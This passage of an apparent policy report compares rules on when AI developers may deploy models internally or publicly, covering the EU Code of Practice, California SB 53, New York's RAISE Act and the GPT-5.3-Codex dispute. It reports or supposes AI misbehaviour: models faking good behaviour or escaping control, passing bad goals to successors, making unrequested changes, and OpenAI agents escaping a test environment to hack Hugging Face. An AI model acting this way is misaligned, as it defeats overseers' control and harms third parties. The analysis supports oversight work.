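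Outsiders would have trouble checking whether Anthropic follows its rule. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself which work improves capabilities and which improves safety. Better monitoring software, for example, might do both. Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators with "employee-like access". They would be well placed to check, but Mowshowitz argues that they have less access than that description implies.

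Amodei also wants a law that makes developers assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they train a frontier model or deploy it internally. That would be stricter than the July version of Anthropic's policy, which allows the published analysis to come after internal use begins.

### Does delaying public release do more harm than good?

AI Futures Notes objects to holding back public releases unless the developer also slows development and internal deployment. A company uses one model to help build the next. If the first model has bad goals and does most of the research, it may pass those goals on to a successor capable of taking over. By the time the company tests the successor for public release, it may be too late to intervene, because a model that capable could fake good behaviour or escape.

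The post also argues that delay leaves everyone else with weaker models. Governments and the public are slower to understand what AI can do, outside researchers have worse tools for safety work, and a few companies keep the best systems to themselves. Sharing a model with selected partners provides only some of the benefits of releasing it. The author tentatively believes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because models at that level pose little risk of global catastrophe.

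The post also gives several good reasons to delay public release. Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also keeps competitors from using the model in their own AI research, and the author thinks such use may be the biggest downside of releasing it publicly. Delaying a launch could also be a first step towards delaying internal use.

The objection supports moving the first safety check earlier, to before internal use. If testing takes six weeks and staff use the model during that time while the public waits, the company gets a six-week head start. Making staff wait too would remove that advantage, although a company that did this alone could fall behind competitors that didn't.

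Staff regain a head start over the public when a model needs further tests before public release. If the Monday company gave version 12 to staff after two weeks of tests but made the public wait six weeks for the biology study, the head start would be four weeks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the possible harm. A four-week delay would be worth accepting to learn whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, and AI Futures Notes accepts that delay probably reduces short-term risk for the first models that might enable catastrophic misuse. The delay would be harder to justify if the only unfinished test were of the model's tone.

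By this standard, Anthropic's November measures have opposite effects, provided they applied to the same model. Pausing general release increases the company's head start, while limiting internal deployment reduces it. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could similarly increase OpenAI's head start, since cancelling a public launch doesn't by itself end internal use.

AI Futures Notes goes further than the 14-day wait and argues that companies should publicly release models nearly able to automate AI research before using them for that research internally. Anthropic's rule would guarantee this order only if the company released each model within 14 days of training it, which would leave very little time for safety tests.

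An internal-use risk report could reduce the difference between what the developer and outsiders know, even if the model isn't released. Outsiders would learn that a more capable model existed and roughly what it could do. They couldn't try it themselves, so they would still depend on the developer's description.

### What should a record of internal use contain?

A public release record can often treat customers as one group because they reach the model through the same service. Inside the company, one team may use a model to suggest code while another lets it start training runs, so a record of internal use needs a separate entry for each team or group of agents, as in this invented example for version 12.

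| Who has access | Model | Since | Permissions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking-test team | Checkpoint of 13 February | 13 February | Run code on an isolated network | Safety tests |
| 140 engineers | Version 12 | 27 February | Read company code and suggest changes; a person approves each one | Ordinary coding |
| Security team | Version 12 | 28 February | Search named internal systems for flaws; no access to weights | Security |
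| 60 research agents | Version 12 | 14 March | Start training runs on one cluster; no internet; no starting other agents | Building version 13 |

Each entry also needs an approver and an expiry date. Agents need their own entries because they can act without a person reading each step. If an agent is allowed to start others, the record should show which agent started which and whether the new ones received the same permissions.

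Such a record would have helped with the overnight research job that the company found on 30 March, because the launch record couldn't show who ran the job, what else it could access, or when it had started. A complete list of permissions would be useful to an attacker, so the company might show it only to auditors and regulators.

The start date determines how much work the company has to check if a test goes badly. Suppose the long computer tasks show on 13 March that version 12 sometimes makes changes nobody asked for. Engineers have used it since 27 February, so staff need to review two weeks of code. If research agents had started on the same day, staff would also have to check every training run and training dataset the agents had touched.

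Shutting down version 12 wouldn't undo the work it had already done. If it had graded the answers used to train version 13, its mistakes could remain in version 13. The record should therefore link each internal use to what it produced, so that the company can find and replace it.

Anthropic plans to collect much of this information. Its Responsible Scaling Policy describes a goal called "eyes on everything", under which the company would log all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models. A company that does this shouldn't use the model it is investigating to search the logs. The Monday company could use version 11 to check the logs for version 12, if version 11 had finished its own tests.

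## What do the law and official codes allow?

The rules for frontier AI developers mostly govern what a developer must publish or hand over when it releases a model, and largely let the developer choose its safety evaluations. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to forbidding a release before testing is finished. It requires a finished risk assessment at launch but lets the developer deliver the report up to three weeks after launch. California requires a public report by launch, but that report need only cover the assessments the developer made under its own safety framework.

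The table also includes New York's similar law and two formal exceptions, one for high-risk systems in the EU and one for US government agencies.

| Rule | Needed by launch | May come later | Who must be told | On default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: new model | Full risk assessment | Full Model Report, up to 15 business days late, if the AI Office accepts the developer's good faith and gets an interim report at once | EU AI Office | The Code is voluntary, but the Commission can fine developers that break the AI Act |
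| EU Code: deliberate change that calls for a report update | Repeated assessment and completed update | Delivery of the update | EU AI Office | Same |
| EU Code: other developments that undermine the report | Not applicable | Repeated assessment and update, within "a reasonable amount of time" | EU AI Office | Same |
| California SB 53: new or substantially modified frontier model | Public transparency report | Any test that the developer's framework doesn't require before launch | The public | Up to $1 million per violation |
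| California SB 53: internal use | Published framework that covers internal use | Summaries of risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Same |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Public transparency report, much as in California | Much as in California | The public | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
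| EU AI Act, Article 46 | A national authority's permission, except in emergencies | Completion of the conformity assessment | The authority, which tells the Commission and other member states | After a refused emergency use, the user must stop and discard the outputs |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Written waiver from the agency's chief AI officer | The waived safeguard, which may never follow | The White House budget office and, in summary, the public | Without a waiver, an agency that can't meet the requirements must stop using the system |

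### Does the EU Code allow a late assessment?

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* offers developers a way to demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety commitments, set out by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, cover only models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could harm people on a large scale. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign must write a Model Report for each of these models and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The public gets at most a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

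Under Measure 7.7, a signatory must normally give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The signatory may take up to 15 more business days if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the signatory is going ahead, including why it considers the risks acceptable, and describe any important changes to the wider risk landscape. One such change would be a model whose written reasoning people find harder to follow. The detailed account of the safeguards and their limits, and any reports by outside evaluators, can wait for the full report.

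Measure 7.7 lets a signatory deliver its report up to 15 business days late, but the tests must still be finished before release. Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment "at least before placing the model on the market". The signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one (which includes testing the model), and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. The extra time for the report doesn't replace the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most testing.

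Suppose the Monday company had signed the Code and version 12 counted as a model with systemic risk. Its full report would be due on 23 March, fifteen business days after 2 March. The biology study is due on 20 March, so the company could include the result and still deliver the report on time. It would probably still have broken Measure 1.2, because it launched before it had finished analysing the biology risk.

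The company has one reasonable defence. Measure 1.2 doesn't name the tests that make up a full assessment, so the company could argue that it assumed version 12's biology skills were dangerous, added filters strong enough for that case, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The biology study would then determine whether it could relax the filters. Anthropic reasoned this way when it released Claude Opus 4 with precautionary protections. The defence works only if the company tested the filters before launch, and it is hard to reconcile with a release record that lists the study as a condition for clearing the version. Signatories must keep track of their key risk decisions and show them to the AI Office on request, so the Office could compare the defence with the release record.

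Measure 7.7 doesn't define good faith or specify whether the Office has to give its view before the launch. A developer could release a model, send the interim report the same day, and learn a week later that the Office didn't accept its reasons for the delay. By then the developer would have been late for a week without permission.

Outsiders may never learn how often developers use the extra time, because Measure 7.7 doesn't require the developer or the Office to announce that a report is late. The limit is generous compared with past gaps in publication. In February 2025, OpenAI published its Deep Research card 17 business days after launch, only two more than the Code would allow for a Model Report. The Code didn't exist then, and a public system card is a different document from a confidential report to a regulator.

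### Changes to a model already on the market

After launch, Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the signatory must repeat the full assessment and finish updating the report before customers get the change.

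Suppose the Monday company plans to give version 12 a tool for ordering laboratory supplies. The tool could make a biological attack easier, so the company would have to reassess the model and update its report before switching the tool on. If a researcher instead discovers a new way to bypass version 12's refusals, the company hasn't chosen the change and can't finish the assessment in advance, so it has "a reasonable amount of time" from when it becomes aware of the problem. Samwald and colleagues don't say how many days that is.

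Signatories have five business days to give the AI Office a report update once it is confirmed, and Measure 7.7 allows the 15-day delay for updates as well. When a company deliberately changes a model, it must already have completed the update, so the delay can postpone only delivery. The delay is therefore most useful for a new model, whose report the developer may still be writing at launch.

The Code's examples of material changes include further training, access to more tools, and more computing power for each answer. The last example is relevant to products such as GPT-5.4 Pro, which is probably the Thinking model making several attempts at each problem. If the extra attempts materially improve a model's dangerous abilities, a signatory can't avoid a new assessment on the grounds that the weights are the same. It can still argue that the improvement isn't material, and existing rules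 on served models leave the meaning of "material" unclear.

The Code lets a signatory reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate to the model's risks. The Monday company could rely on version 12's results for its smaller April variant if it could explain why they still applied. It couldn't reuse the biology result, because that study was inconclusive for version 12.

For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's test. The six-month requirement helps catch a series of small changes, none of which seemed material when the developer made it.

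The AI Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs the Code. Breaking the Code isn't automatically illegal, and following it doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What California requires on launch day

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting operations used in any later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

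A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

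SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's 15 days. If the Monday company were a large frontier developer with a half-written system card, it would be in breach on 2 March unless it had published the required summaries in some other form. Google would also have been in breach if Gemini 3.5 Flash counts as a frontier model under the law, the newsletter author handyai was right that it had no model card the day after launch, and Google hadn't published the information elsewhere. It's unclear whether the model counts, because Google hasn't disclosed how much computing it used to train it.

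The Monday company could meet the summary requirement without finishing the biology study. The law requires summaries of the assessments that a developer has *conducted* under its framework, but not a list of tests still running. The company could write up the four finished tests on Sunday night, publish the summary on Monday morning, and leave out the other two. It couldn't claim that testing was complete, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Leaving out the unfinished biology test might also mislead readers, but the law doesn't define when an omission becomes deceptive.

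A large developer has to write, publish and follow a safety plan called a frontier AI framework, which mainly determines what the company may leave unfinished at launch. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model. If the Monday company commits in its framework to running all six tests before launch, it breaks the law by releasing version 12 after four. If it commits only to having the head of safety review the available evidence, the same launch may be legal.

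A developer can also rewrite its framework, and has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. The Monday company could drop the requirement for a biology test on Sunday 1 March, launch on Monday, and publish the new framework on 31 March, a day after version 12's release expires. The attorney general could respond that, until then, the company was violating the only framework outsiders could read. A rule that changes take effect only on publication would prevent this dispute.

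The law's definition of deployment covers small launches too. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sending 5% of customers to version 12 or offering a "preview" to selected businesses would therefore count. Giving the model to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation doesn't count. Without this exception, developers would have to publish a safety report before outside testers could start work.

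California's law leaves it to each developer to explain how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, after the law took effect. If Pro is the Thinking model with extra software around it, OpenAI could reasonably regard it as the same model. But a developer that treated a large gain in biology scores as a substantial modification would conclude that Pro needed a new report. Unlike the EU Code, the law doesn't mention using extra computing power for each answer.

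### Internal use under SB 53

Under SB 53, using a model internally isn't deployment, so it doesn't require a transparency report. A large developer's framework must still cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also cover how the company reviews its assessments before using a model extensively internally.

The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office in writing. If version 12's developer sent a summary on 26 February and gave staff the model the next day, the office might not learn about version 12 until late May, long after the company would have launched, extended or withdrawn it.

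The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Confidentiality has an advantage, because a description of what a model can access inside a company would help a thief. But it means outside researchers must rely on voluntary publications, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports, to learn anything about unreleased models.

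SB 53 has a similar gap for accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Under the law's definitions, a loss of control counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident can also qualify if the harm comes from a catastrophic risk, or if the model deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in that compromises another company's data can easily meet none of these conditions.

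In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and The Next Web reported that the changes might not pass in time. The proposal would address accidents during testing, but it wouldn't require developers to finish testing before launch.

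In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release. OpenAI and other large technology companies had strongly opposed the bill.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex?

SB 53's reliance on company frameworks led to a dispute within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had placed in the High class for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of launching the model without safeguards the framework required.

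These safeguards protect against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its users, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project reads the rule as requiring them for any model rated High for hacking. OpenAI replied that a model needs them only if it has a High rating "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and that the rule therefore didn't apply.

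OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch. That seems right as a matter of good practice, because a company that interprets its own safety rule on the day it needs the rule to permit a launch will struggle to convince anyone that the launch didn't influence the interpretation.

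Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence was open to question. OpenAI said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an older and less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

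A precautionary rule would have required the safeguards until OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy. OpenAI instead went without them because long-range autonomy had not been demonstrated. SB 53 requires neither approach, because it lets the developer set the burden of proof in its own framework. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the dispute from the published results, since both sides agree that no test measures autonomy conclusively.

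OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. If a court disagreed, good faith might not be a complete defence. The law excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith, but it doesn't excuse breaking the framework itself. Good faith could still affect the size of the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

The dispute also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. A company can be fined for skipping a particular test it promised to run before every launch, but it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate evaluation". Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law required little, since a developer can adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The group's later complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers relied on the same duty to follow a published framework,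 and it was possible only because OpenAI had made a specific promise.

### What the attorney general did next

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. In February 2026 the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but would not confirm or deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, later acted against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena for information about incidents involving OpenAI's models and said the department was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)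 accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules. Press accounts of the suit don't mention SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex, so the case seems unlikely to settle what OpenAI's framework required in February. But the suit does concern how a developer behaves while it is still testing a model, which SB 53 barely covers. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

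The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since taken steps including detailed technical reports and stronger safeguards.

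The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, along with the surrender of profits from the alleged violations. It is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. At that rate, 200 violations by each defendant would cost $1 million in total, the most that SB 53 allows for a single violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court order would probably matter much more than either sum. If the state wins, developers could become liable for testing a model unsafely even if they never release it, and a developer that described unfinished tests as complete could face a similar deception claim.

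### New York and Illinois

In 2025, the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than California's SB 53. It would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given the state a reason to object to a launch while a worrying test was still running. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The final version drops the ban and largely follows SB 53, requiring a framework and a transparency report at or before release.

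New York's law requires a developer to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. New York's maximum penalty is also higher, rising to $3 million after a first violation. Neither difference would stop the Monday company from launching version 12 with four tests finished.

OpenAI has supported both the New York law and SB 315, which passed in Illinois. The Next Web describes both as having stronger requirements than California's law. Stronger requirements don't necessarily mean stricter rules about release. New York requires faster incident reports, for example, but a law can require more of a developer after something goes wrong and still let the developer decide when testing is finished.

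A national law could also override all three. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and the Trump administration has been trying to stop states from regulating AI on their own.

### Two formal exceptions

Article 46 of the EU AI Act is much closer to a true conditional release than anything in the Code or SB 53. High-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in policing, medical care or critical infrastructure, normally have to pass a conformity assessment before anyone may sell or use them. Under Article 46, a national market surveillance authority can allow a particular system into use while the assessment is under way, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. This exception has no practical use for a system until the assessment requirement applies to it.

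The permission lasts for a limited time, and the assessment must be completed without undue delay. The authority may grant it only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements for high-risk systems, so the exception covers a system's unfinished assessment, not doubts about its safety. The authority must also tell the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 calendar days to object. The Monday company couldn't use Article 46 to launch a general chat model early in response to a competitor's Friday launch.

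In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities can start using a system before they have permission, as long as they request it during or after the use. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and discard all the results. Discarding the results goes further than a rollback, and it is more realistic for a police force that knows where its results are than for a company that handles a million requests a day.

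In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum safeguards for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing the system before deployment and assessing its likely impact. An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of them for a particular use, and the waiver may never expire.

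After assessing the risks of that use, the officer must explain in writing why meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical agency operations. The agency must track the waiver, report it to the budget office and publish a summary. For example, an agency might waive a lengthy test of a system that helps locate survivors after an earthquake. The memorandum governs only agencies' own use of AI, so a waiver doesn't release the developer from any duties in California or the EU.

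A waiver also differs from the terms on which the Monday company released version 12. The company still owes the biology result and has set a date for withdrawing the version. An agency that waives a test may not owe anyone the result, so its record should list the test as "none planned" unless the officer has scheduled it.
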